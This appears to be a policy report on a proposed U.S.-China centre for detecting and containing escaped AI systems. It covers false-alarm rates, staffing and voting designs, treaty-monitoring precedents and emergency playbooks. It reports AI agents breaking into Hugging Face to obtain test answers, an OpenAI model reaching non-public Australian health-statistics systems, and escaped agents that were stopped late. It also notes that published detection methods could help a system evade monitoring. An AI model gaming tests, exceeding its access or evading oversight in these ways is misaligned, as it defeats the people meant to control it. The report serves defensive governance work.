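Three of the experts assessed which behaviour would distinguish an autonomous AI system from a person using one. They trusted timing least, because although one agent had worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, a later one could pause at night. They put more trust in behaviour that was out of proportion, such as a system doing far more than its task requires or using the skills of a state intelligence service for a trivial goal. The Hugging Face break-in, a few weeks after the study appeared in June 2026, fits this description well, because the agents carried out a sophisticated intrusion to look up test answers. But one case that fits in hindsight does not show how often these signs would be wrong.

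Bollinger and colleagues want a permanent international body to do this work. It would be federated, with governments, universities, civil society groups and individual analysts each contributing findings under common standards. Government AI safety institutes would help it get data that companies keep private. The body would not regulate companies or respond to incidents, because Bollinger and colleagues think a body that handled both monitoring and response would do both badly. They suggest about $50 million for the first two to three years, mainly from philanthropists, with a cap on the share from any one donor or region.

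A body like this could supply a U.S.-China centre with evidence that neither government controlled. It would face few legal obstacles because its material would be mostly public, though some posted conversations contain personal data. The paper acknowledges that its methods have not been tested against a confirmed escape, because none was known when it was written, and that publishing them would help a capable system, or its human users, avoid detection. That second problem would be worse at a joint centre, because each government would learn what the other's analysts look for.

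### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. As an invented example, suppose that a centre examines 10,000 anomalies a year, such as odd network traffic or sudden rentals of computing power, and that one of them is a real escape. An automatic screen catches 95% of real escapes and wrongly flags 1% of the other anomalies, or about 100 a year.

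The screen would wrongly flag 1% of the 9,999 harmless anomalies, or about 100 a year, and would have a 95% chance of flagging the real one. A duty officer would therefore face about two false alarms a week, and any given alarm would have just under a 1% chance of being real (0.95 in 100.94).

Suppose staff put every alarm through a second check that is just as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It would rule out 99 of the 100 false alarms. It would also wrongly dismiss 5% of the real cases that reached it, so the chance of catching a real escape would fall from 95% to about 90%.

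| Method | Chance of catching the real case | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95% | About 100 | 0.9% |
| Two independent checks | 90% | About 1 | 47% |
| Two checks, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 90% | About 50 | 1.8% |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the two checks being independent. If an American and a Chinese analyst study the same network data, they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. It would be much better to search network traffic and then ask the developer, which can look at its own logs. Independence is also a good argument for a joint centre, because American and Chinese data come from different networks and companies. An alarm from each country would therefore be stronger evidence than two alarms from the same country.

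The result also depends on how rare real cases are. If ten of the 10,000 anomalies were real, an alarm that passed both checks would be right about 90% of the time. Nobody knows the true rate, and 95% is probably generous for a system that may be trying to hide. The centre could still match its response to the evidence by quietly asking the company about a single alarm and sending a notification only after a second, independent sign.

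### The outages of November 2026

The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists a week of technology failures in the United States. These failures give some idea of what such a centre would have to sort through.

| Date | Organisation | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Failure during a server upgrade, later traced to a hidden defect in a network repair |
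| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Network malfunction, which stopped flights nationwide for over four hours |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug affecting internal hardware |
| 16 November | United Airlines | System outage |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance |

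The halt to flights was the longest of its kind in 25 years, and the run of failures drew public attention to AI. But the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft ruled out "AI / agents" as the cause of its own outage.

An automatic screen might well have flagged seven large failures in seven days. As a second check, a centre would have asked each operator for the cause and looked for direct signs of an AI system in the affected networks. The operators gave mostly ordinary explanations, and nobody has reported any such signs. The centre should therefore have recorded the cluster and kept watching, without declaring an incident. It could not have reached that decision immediately, because Microsoft needed time to find the defect.

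AI did play an indirect part in at least one case. AI tools had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were hurrying to repair them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems did "not come back up" as expected after the repairs. If many organisations repair the same software at once, several may have failures in the same week without any attacker. A centre that counted each failure as separate evidence would make the mistake in the last row of the calculation.

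A false alarm would also have harmed people outside government. The outages set off panic buying, according to *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), and an official warning about a runaway AI would probably have made it worse.

News broke on 24 November of one real attack, a breach of an unclassified CIA system for handling open-source intelligence. Grantham-Philips and colleagues could not establish who was responsible and reported no sign that an AI system had acted alone. Unlike the outages, the breach had not grounded aircraft or emptied shelves, so analysts who judged urgency by public disruption would have looked at it last.

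## Who would run the centre, and why bring in third-country experts?

Washington and Beijing could build the centre as two national offices linked by a communications line, as one office with American and Chinese staff, or as an office in a third country with outsiders on the staff. Linked national offices would be the quickest to set up and use. Third-country experts would mainly help judge what happened if the two governments gave conflicting accounts. They could do little without access to evidence, as officers from four "neutral" countries discovered in Korea in 1953.

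### Three designs

| Design | Speed | Secrecy | Trust in findings | If relations freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked national offices | Minutes, once the sender has approval | Each side keeps its own data | Low, since each side has only the other's account | Both offices stay open, but either may stop answering |
| Joint centre | Fast between colleagues, slow for a shared report | Each side sees whatever the other submits | Moderate, since both examine the same evidence | Either government can recall its staff |
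| Third-country centre | Slowest, unless warnings can skip the discussion | More people who might leak, but a neutral may see what a rival may not | Highest, if the outsiders are independent and have evidence | Work can continue with fewer people and less data |

The American and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are linked national offices. An officer in one capital writes a message and an officer in the other reads it, so the two never have to agree on wording. Each works in their own country, so a diplomatic quarrel cannot get them expelled. But if the United States and China set up offices like these, the American office could not verify a Chinese report that an escaped model was no longer running.

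In a joint centre, the Americans could ask their Chinese colleagues how they knew something, but the two groups might disagree. The plan for the Moscow data centre gave its two heads equal rights, which was fair but left nobody to settle disputes. Disputes are more likely over an intrusion than over missile data, because the attacker may have used someone else's address or faked one. A centre on American or Chinese territory would also depend on the host for visas, and the host's security service would certainly monitor the foreign staff.

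Moving the office to a third country addresses the visa problem. Adding experts from that country, or from several, also changes who decides what the evidence means.

### What outsiders would add

If American and Chinese analysts have equal numbers and nobody else has a vote, each group can block any finding that embarrasses its government. Adding third-country experts with votes means a government has to persuade someone it does not employ before it can block a finding.

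Outsiders could also vouch for a fact without revealing its source. Suppose American intelligence has tapped a server in Shenzhen and seen an escaped model running on it. Washington would not show Beijing the intercept, because that would reveal the tap. It might show the intercept to a Swiss analyst, who could tell the Chinese staff that the model was still active. This would work only if the analyst could recognise a forged or misread intercept, and the analyst would still see only what Washington had selected. The analyst might also have to withhold the server's address to avoid revealing the tap, even though the address is what the Chinese would most need to stop the model.

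*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests joint research on a similar arrangement for model weights. A third party with no access to the weights would check that a company protected them properly, much as nuclear inspectors check how a country handles its material.

Other countries have a stake too. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal exercise, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. A bilateral centre would have had no duty to warn Australia. The dangerous system may also come from a third country, as in Ruhl's hotline scenario in Lawfare.

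This is a good reason to send warnings to other governments, but a weaker reason to hire their citizens. Australia could receive an alert without having an Australian on the staff. Hiring them might still encourage their governments to report incidents to the centre, which would give it data from more networks.

### What outsiders would cost

Each additional nationality on the staff gives a foreign intelligence service another person to recruit and another home government to pressure. The Moscow plan barred passing data to third countries without written consent, and an AI centre with third-country staff would need the U.S. and Chinese governments to give such consent in advance for at least some material.

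Expertise is also scarce. Most of the people who have trained frontier models work for American or Chinese companies, and governments may keep outsiders away from the newest systems. In June 2026 the U.S. government used export controls to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By mid-July it had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to Brookings. A Singaporean analyst might therefore have to assess a runaway model that they could not legally use under American law. Exceptions are possible, since the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5. Much of the centre's work would also be tracing network traffic and reading server logs, which people in many countries do well.

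The countries with the most relevant experience are mostly American allies. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia all have government institutes that work on AI safety, but Beijing would probably regard an expert from any of them as effectively American. Washington would be just as wary of a Russian or a Pakistani. Excluding every country that either side distrusts would considerably shorten the list of candidates and rule out many of the best qualified.

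More people also take longer to agree. This would do the most damage if the centre had to vote before it could warn anyone.

### The argument for keeping it bilateral

Elmgren and Koh want their incident channel to include only the United States and China. They argue that these two countries lead in frontier AI, and that having few parties makes coordination easier and keeps out competing political agendas.

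These are good reasons for the channel they designed. It carries technical facts, leaves out attribution and imposes no duties, so an outsider would have almost nothing to decide. But if a centre has to assess conflicting evidence, two parties alone have no way to resolve a disagreement. An escaped model can also run or do harm outside the two countries that lead in AI.

Elmgren and Koh's point about coordination is harder to answer, because two governments that have not yet named an office to take warning calls are unlikely to agree quickly on a panel of third-country experts. Brookings would also begin with regular exchanges between American and Chinese specialists and perhaps widen these into an international network over time. The practical compromise is to keep the warning line bilateral. Once it works, the two governments could bring in outsiders, but only to assess what happened.

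### Neutral officers in Korea

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 banned both sides from bringing in reinforcements or additional weapons, and created the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that they complied. The American-led UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. "Neutral" meant only that a country's combat forces had not fought in the war. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes how the arrangement broke down within three years.

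The commission had 20 inspection teams, and each pair of countries supplied half the officers on every team. In North Korea the teams had to announce inspections two hours ahead and could not examine original documents. At the border station of Manpo they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched North Korea's reports exactly. A Swedish delegate told the commission, "In the North, the inspection teams have seen and heard nothing." From April 1954 the teams faced similar restrictions in the South.

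The voting rule made things worse, because a two-to-two split among the four members stopped any action. The British minister Selwyn Lloyd gave Parliament examples in 1954, recorded in Hansard. Polish and Czechoslovak members had blocked some inspections, and where a team did investigate, they could still prevent an agreed report. In October 1953 the UN Command alleged that North Korea had brought in aircraft in crates. After a delay, inspectors found many new combat aircraft at an airfield. North Korea said the aircraft had been there since before the armistice but would not produce the log books, and the commission never issued a joint report.

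American officials also accused the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations of spying in the South. One essay in *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace* is titled "Under Chinese Command: Czechoslovakia in the NNSC, Year One". In June 1956 the UN Command ended inspections in the South, and the commission withdrew its teams from both sides. Diplomats used much the same balance in Vietnam in 1973, with Poland and Hungary on one side and Canada and Indonesia on the other, but Canada left after six months.

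The Korean commission still exists. Five Swiss and five Swedish officers work south of the border, according to the Swiss Armed Forces' *NNSC* (2025), and Poland still takes part in annual consultations. Swissinfo reports that North Korea has refused to recognise the commission since 1995. Jonsson thinks it helped keep the peace even after it lost its inspectors, and both Koreas wanted it to stay after 1956. But a body can last 73 years without doing the job its founders gave it, so survival alone is a poor test of whether an AI centre works.

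The trains at Manpo are the main warning for an AI centre. If companies and governments prepare every log the staff see, even neutral staff will confirm whatever the logs were prepared to show. The bias in the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission came from how its members were chosen. Each side picked two countries it expected to be friendly, and the even number let either pair block the other. Experts whom both governments had accepted would be less likely to split this way.

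### Inspectors and analysts in Vienna

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, employs inspectors from many countries, who may not take instructions from their own governments. A country must consent to each inspector assigned to it and may later withdraw that consent, in which case the agency proposes someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's board takes up the matter.

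This right makes inspections easier to accept, but a government can use it to remove the most knowledgeable inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several inspectors, who the agency's head said made up about a third of its most experienced group there. Such refusals would harm an AI centre more, because it would have far fewer experts available as replacements.

IAEA inspectors also have a legal right to enter nuclear sites, and nobody has proposed a similar right for AI laboratories in both the United States and China. Even in the nuclear field, the two countries have accepted less inspection than most. As recognised nuclear powers, they let the agency inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. They would probably also want to choose which AI companies and data centres the staff could visit.

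The nuclear test-ban organisation, also in Vienna, is more like a warning centre. About 300 stations and laboratories around the world monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. They send their data to an international centre, where computers produce a first list of events within hours and analysts review it over the following days. Member governments can get both the raw data and the analysis. The centre describes an event's time, place and size, but leaves each government to decide whether it was a nuclear test.

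This division of labour keeps the staff out of the most political question. It also limits the damage a biased analyst can do, because a government that distrusts the analysis can have its own scientists examine the same recordings. The test-ban treaty has never come into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it, yet both countries host stations and receive the data. They might similarly take part in an AI centre long before they were ready to sign a treaty about it.

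The organisation still relies on governments to keep their stations connected. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian naval test site, several Russian stations that monitor radioactivity stopped transmitting, though they later came back online. If a data feed to an AI centre stopped during a suspected incident, the staff would have reason to ask questions, but they would have lost the data when they most needed it.

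### Candidate hosts in Washington and Beijing

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead the American side, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The State Department already runs the American end of the nuclear message link and has a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. CAISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, so it knows whom to call at each company.

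CAISI has little power of its own, however. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to Asia Society. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put a new executive order into effect. The order gave national security agencies the lead in classified tests of models' hacking abilities. A CAISI officer might therefore recognise a dangerous capability but be unable to explain it to Chinese colleagues.

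Elmgren and Koh pair these agencies with China's Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator. The ministry's arms control chief, Sun Xiaobo, coordinates its AI work and has co-chaired talks on AI with Britain. But Asia Society judges that the ministry lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI. The Cyberspace Administration has technical staff and a short route to the top leadership, so it might wait less time for permission to answer. It is both a government body and a Communist Party organ, and its director is a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. Elmgren and Koh recommend that it take part only as a government body.

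China has no direct equivalent of CAISI. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network of universities and institutes that does not test models itself, although some members do. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), internationally connected experts developed the association so that China could take part in global discussions of frontier AI risks. The centre could recruit good analysts from its members, but one of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist.

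The State Department and the Foreign Ministry helped lead the 2024 Geneva talks, but finance and trade officials handled the September 2026 talks, as Stanciuc reported. Asia Society notes that the Treasury does not usually play a major role in AI and that its small team would struggle to coordinate other agencies. Finance officials may be able to negotiate a centre, but someone else would have to run it.

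American national laboratories could help train the staff. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) offers Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center for contacts with Chinese experts. Sandia knows a great deal about monitoring agreements, but it also designs parts of nuclear weapons, so it would be an awkward place to send Chinese officials.

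### Candidate hosts elsewhere

Singapore has the best practical case. It works in English and Mandarin, shares Beijing's time zone and has its own AI safety institute. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists participants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Beijing might object to Singapore's military ties with the United States, which include regular visits by American warships.

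Switzerland has long hosted international bodies, and its laws already provide for their immunities and tax status. That would avoid the disputes that held up the Moscow centre. Geneva also hosted the first U.S.-China talks on AI risks, in 2024. But Switzerland joined European sanctions against Russia in 2022, and Moscow no longer regards it as neutral. China could raise the same objection if a crisis over Taiwan led to sanctions.

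Each existing international group leaves out one of the two countries. The network of national AI safety institutes, founded in November 2024, includes the United States but not China. Its members could supply experienced testers, but the network in its current form could not host the centre.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization has the opposite problem. The United States is not a member and would hardly send sensitive data to an organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai and Russia among its founders. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. The founders also include Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organisation as part of an effort to shape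 technology governance outside the United Nations.

A broader body is also possible. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for cross-border monitoring networks modelled on the IAEA and the UN's climate science panel. Such a body would be better suited to regular assessments of where AI is heading than to emergency calls.

The two governments could instead choose a few individual countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers useful tests for comparing them: whether a country's cyber emergency team belongs to an international network, whether it has an agreement to share information on AI risks, and whether it has joined multinational exercises with AI scenarios since 2024. A country that met all three would at least have staff who are used to handling foreign data.

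### A sample design

One illustrative design keeps a direct line between the two national offices and adds a 40-person centre in Singapore, with third-country experts from Singapore, Switzerland and Brazil.

| Staff | American | Chinese | Third-country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch officers | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Assessment panel | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Translators | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Technical, legal and office staff | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
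| **Total** | **11** | **11** | **18** | **40** |

One American, one Chinese and one third-country watch officer are on duty at all times, with a translator. Each post has 21 eight-hour shifts a week. Five people working five shifts each would cover 25, but only 20 if leave, illness and training took up a fifth of their time. Each post therefore needs at least six people.

Any watch officer may send a warning to both capitals at once, marked as unconfirmed, without a vote or a colleague's consent. The panel then meets, by video if necessary, and aims to issue a first assessment within two hours. The assessment covers whether the system is still running, which networks it has reached and how sure the panel is. It does not assign blame or order anyone to act, which might make it easier for Washington to accept.

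A finding needs five of the seven votes:

| Members in favour | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both members from one country and all three outsiders | 5 | Finding issued |
| All four Americans and Chinese, and one outsider | 5 | Finding issued |
| Both members from one country and two outsiders | 4 | No finding |
| All four Americans and Chinese, but no outsider | 4 | No finding |

Neither country can block a finding alone or win a vote with the support of only two of the three third-country experts. If the vote fails, the panel still sends both governments the evidence it is free to share, with each member's opinion. Both governments must accept all three experts, because an expert chosen by one side alone could act as that side's veto, as happened in Korea. Each government may refuse three candidates for a post. The centre then draws lots among those who remain, so neither government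 can keep a post empty by refusing everyone.

The staff handle data under three rules:

- Everyone sees public material and official notifications, and both capitals receive copies immediately, so that their own experts can check the work.
- A government may show secret evidence to the three outsiders alone. They may report what they conclude from it, but may not copy it or describe it to anyone else, including their own governments.
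- Model weights and full company logs stay where they are. The outsiders may ask to examine logs on the company's premises, and the panel records every refusal.

The last rule does not let the centre force access, so a determined government could still limit it to trivial checks. A record of refusals would at least show the other government how little the panel had to work with.

If one government recalled its people, third-country officers would cover its watch post and keep sending it warnings. The five remaining panel members could issue a finding only if they all agreed. That would give the country that stayed a veto, which would give the one that left a reason to come back.

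## What would a joint response playbook contain?

A joint playbook would list what each government does once either declares an AI incident, what it tells the other, and which few steps both must approve. Each government would do nearly all the work on its own territory, because neither is likely to let the other give orders to its companies. The United States and China have no such plan. Researchers have published frameworks for a single country or for no country in particular, and China has added AI to its general emergency system. These texts cover most of what a joint playbook would need, but they contain little about a runaway system that is in two countries at once.

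### The parts of a playbook

Emergency plans for floods, reactor accidents and computer break-ins have much the same parts. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Part | Content | Example for an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that puts the plan into effect | A developer cannot stop a copy of its model on outside servers |
| Authority to declare | The official who decides that the trigger has occurred | A duty officer, with a minister's confirmation within a day |
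| Roles | Who does which job | Developer, cloud companies, cybersecurity agencies, foreign ministry |
| Ordered actions | The steps and their sequence | Suspend access, isolate servers, alert other operators |
| Communication | Who tells whom, when and by what route | A notification within four hours, then regular updates |
| Standing down | Conditions for ending the emergency | 48 hours without activity in either country |
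| Review | How the two sides learn from the incident | A shared account of events within 60 days |

Negotiators would probably spend most of their time on what should trigger the playbook, but deciding who can declare an incident could cause more delay. If a declaration needed both governments' agreement, either could block the response by not replying. It would be safer to let each government declare an incident alone and require the other only to acknowledge the message and check its own networks. Because that obligation is small, a minister might authorize a duty officer in advance to accept it.

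It is also unclear who in Washington would declare a loss-of-control event. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found that the U.S. government's AI Action Plan left "open questions around implementation and authorities".

A trigger can also have grades. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a warning scale that runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems already in use, and Level 4 covers widespread incidents with measurable harm. Most of these levels describe a trend across many incidents, so they would help a government decide how many people to keep on watch but would be less useful to an officer dealing with one escaped model.

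### What American preparations lack

The research organisation RAND has studied the problem most directly. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They found gaps at three stages:

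- **Detection.** Governments and developers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. They rely mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use.
- **Escalation.** Companies' safety frameworks take different approaches, and none sets a clear threshold at which an incident should start an emergency response.
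- **Containment.** Ordinary cybersecurity tools such as firewalls are essential but may not be enough. Containment may fail if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and to share more information, including about who is using large amounts of computing power. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. They also recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and protect employees who disclose problems.

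OpenAI's slow response to its escaped agents in 2026 supports the finding on escalation, because one team had noticed the problem weeks before the company began stopping the tests. Most of the recommendations would therefore be worth adopting even if the two governments never agreed on a joint plan, but they help much less with the joint plan itself. Somani and colleagues call for better international coordination but don't specify who should contact whom, or in what order. Zhang and colleagues add that the RAND protocols were designed around Western institutions, not China's emergency system.

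Exercises at RAND give a better idea of what officials would need in the first hours. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same two-hour scenario, each with different participants playing the president's senior national security advisers. In the first turn, the United States was under a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. In the second, set about a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through networks worldwide.

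The players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed. The measures they favoured against China were incompatible with those they favoured against terrorists or a rogue AI. They wanted faster technical analysis, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems. They believed the United States had not done the thinking needed to write such a plan.

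Four runs of one extreme scenario cannot predict how real officials would behave, but the result suggests that a playbook should begin with steps that are right whoever is responsible, such as isolating an infected server. Retaliation and public accusations should wait until the other government has had a chance to say where the system came from.

The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises in April and June 2025 about a sudden loss of control at an AI company. According to the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current models could do.

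Stix and colleagues call their report a playbook, but it mostly concerns prevention. They advise organisations to review where they use an AI system, what it could affect from there and what they permit it to do, and then to cut its permissions to the minimum the task requires. This would make a response easier, since responders would have fewer accounts to close. For emergencies, they recommend response plans that are wide-reaching and easy to carry out.

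### Matching the response to the danger

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, offers the most detailed scheme for choosing a response. It covers only catastrophic cases, in which people no longer control the AI systems and regaining control would be either "extremely costly" or "impossible". The "extremely costly" cases need a response plan. No plan would help in the "impossible" cases, so Gruetzemacher recommends work in advance, such as giving large power systems a physical shutdown that nobody could bypass by computer alone.

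Extremely severe cases are either adversarial, meaning an AI system intentionally works against human control, or accidental, meaning people lose control for other reasons. For example, many systems might interact too fast for anyone to intervene, or society might depend on AI too heavily to switch it off.

Gruetzemacher recommends a ladder of increasingly severe measures for adversarial cases and circuit-breakers for accidental ones. Officials deliberately authorise each step of the ladder and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Circuit-breakers act automatically and are easy to reset, like a trading halt on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. Governments could introduce circuit-breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, but the ladder requires national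 security officials to settle who may authorise each step.

Both approaches have three classes of response:

| Class | Scale | Adversarial case | Accidental case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI tools | Automatic cut-offs, closed test environments, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Closing computing clusters or parts of the network; international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; dividing up national networks |
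| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns in several countries at once; cutting links between them |

To choose a response to an adversarial system, officials also ask how capable it is and how deeply it has become embedded in infrastructure. A capable system that has just escaped and still depends on a few identifiable servers is urgent, because limited measures may soon stop working. A weak system with little access is what Gruetzemacher calls a "nuisance rogue". For accidental cases, officials ask about speed instead of capability.

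Gruetzemacher also proposes that officials use a class of containment only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the containment would cause. This rule does not account for uncertainty about whether a system has really escaped. Suppose closing part of a cloud company's network would cost $100 million, and an escaped system there would otherwise do $500 million of harm. If closure prevents all of that harm, it is worth the cost on average when the chance of a real escape is above 20% (100 divided by 500).

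In the earlier false-alarm example, an alarm had just under a 1% chance of being real after passing one check, which is too low to justify closure, and a 47% chance after passing two independent checks, which is high enough. Isolating one rented server disrupts very little, so an operator could reasonably do it on much weaker evidence.

The scheme separates containment, which stops the harm from growing, from what Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralization, which removes its source. If officials restore networks before removing the source, the harm may start again. After a circuit-breaker trips, systems should therefore restart in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them. Recovery has to repair the damage from the response as well as from the incident, so Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare supplies of food, medicine and power beforehand.

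Gruetzemacher acknowledges two limitations that are very important for a joint plan. The scheme leaves out detection and verification, and it does not explain how countries would coordinate, even though no single country could manage a widely distributed incident without either cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty. It also gives officials no way to tell an adversarial case from an accidental one. In the first hours, they would often not know why an agent was on someone else's servers, so their first steps would have to suit both cases.

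### China's four emergency phases

Chinese officials would start from a general emergency system. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention, early warning, rescue and reconstruction. Chinese authorities have used this sequence for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics.

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 brought AI into this system by listing AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. But the listing does not tell a duty officer what to do about an escaped model, and Zhang and colleagues judge that China's preparations for AI emergencies remain underdeveloped. They suggest measures for each phase, including these:

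| Phase | Suggested measures for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safety measures that take effect at set levels of capability; direct lines between developers and authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities; cloud companies and authorities watching for models that copy themselves |
| Response and rescue | Suspending or restricting access to the model; reporting to regulators or the public |
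| Recovery and reconstruction | Reviews that look for failures without assigning blame; rehearsals based on past incidents |

Zhang and colleagues are mainly interested in the first two phases. They compare their subject to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

China's closest equivalent to a playbook for AI companies is a 2025 guide from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. It covers providers of generative AI and the departments that respond to incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert. Under the guide, providers should set up a response team, train it regularly and write plans for each category and level of incident. The guide grades severity by factors such as the importance of the affected services and data and the size of business losses, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025).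 Those criteria suit a data leak better than an escaped model, which might not cause any financial losses at first.

China has since added rules for AI agents. Guidelines from May 2026 require developers to get better at noticing when an agent misbehaves, stopping it and repairing the effects, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The guidelines also name "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

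After OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The emergency response team CNCERT warned that the agent might misunderstand its users and delete their emails and important data. The episode fell far short of a catastrophe, as Zhang and colleagues note, but it indicates that Beijing can move quickly when the users are state bodies. Responding to an agent on servers rented from a private company would be harder.

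### Where American and Chinese procedures match

The two countries' technical staff already follow similar steps. A 2012 guide from NIST, the American standards agency, divides incident response into preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. According to LexisNexis, the four stages used by China's TC260 are preparation, monitoring and early warning, handling, and review and improvement. A joint playbook could adopt either set with few changes.

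Chinese and American companies also have similar procedures. Huawei Cloud's *SEC10-02 Developing an Incident Response Plan* tells customers to isolate affected systems or accounts, disconnect them from the network, stop services and repair the flaws, all steps that American security teams would recognise. Alibaba Cloud advises customers to write their playbooks before an incident and warns that writing them is often the hardest part of the work.

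The differences are mostly about authority:

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stages of response | Four stages in NIST's 2012 guide | Four similar stages in TC260's guide |
| Severity | No clear threshold for a loss-of-control emergency | Four levels for generative AI incidents |
| Power over developers | Largely voluntary at federal level; reporting duties in some states | Security assessments before public release; rules for agents |
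| Leadership | Several agencies, with no settled lead for AI incidents | Central leadership in sector plans, but no publicly named lead for the channel |

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 expanded voluntary federal oversight of frontier models without requiring a licence or advance approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* reports that the order also created a clearinghouse under the Treasury where companies and agencies find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse could help fix the flaws an escaped model had used, but it has no evident power to order a developer to stop a test.

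Chinese plans put more weight on central command. The industry ministry's emergency plan for data-security incidents, which is not an AI plan, puts a leading group in the ministry in charge and calls for "unified command" (统一指挥). It also makes whoever runs a business responsible for its data security, so a Chinese company would have to act first, much as an American one would.

A joint plan would still be possible if its wording allowed for these differences. An instruction that "the government shall order the developer to suspend the model" might suit China, but the United States would need "the government shall ask". The plan could instead require a result, such as ending access to the model within two hours, and let each country achieve it under its own law.

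A shared text may also come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI* (2026) drafts guidelines for managing security incidents in generative AI services, and China's industry ministry is among its sponsors. ITU recommendations are voluntary, so the United States could borrow definitions without taking on a new obligation. U.S. officials who dislike global governance of AI might still avoid a text that China had helped to draft.

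### Parallel actions and joint actions

A joint response playbook could contain parallel actions, which each government takes under its own law and then reports to the other, and joint actions, which neither takes until both agree. Most proposals rely almost entirely on parallel action and create no joint command. Elmgren and Koh limit their channel to voluntary communication. Godek and Elmgren add consultation and review after an incident, but they do not create a body that could give orders during one.

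Leaving each government in charge of its own response is sensible as well as politically convenient. Under a joint command, an American official might have to instruct a Chinese cloud company, or a Chinese official an American one, and both would need new legal powers. A joint command would also be slower, and isolating servers, suspending accounts and warning operators are urgent tasks that each government or its companies can do alone.

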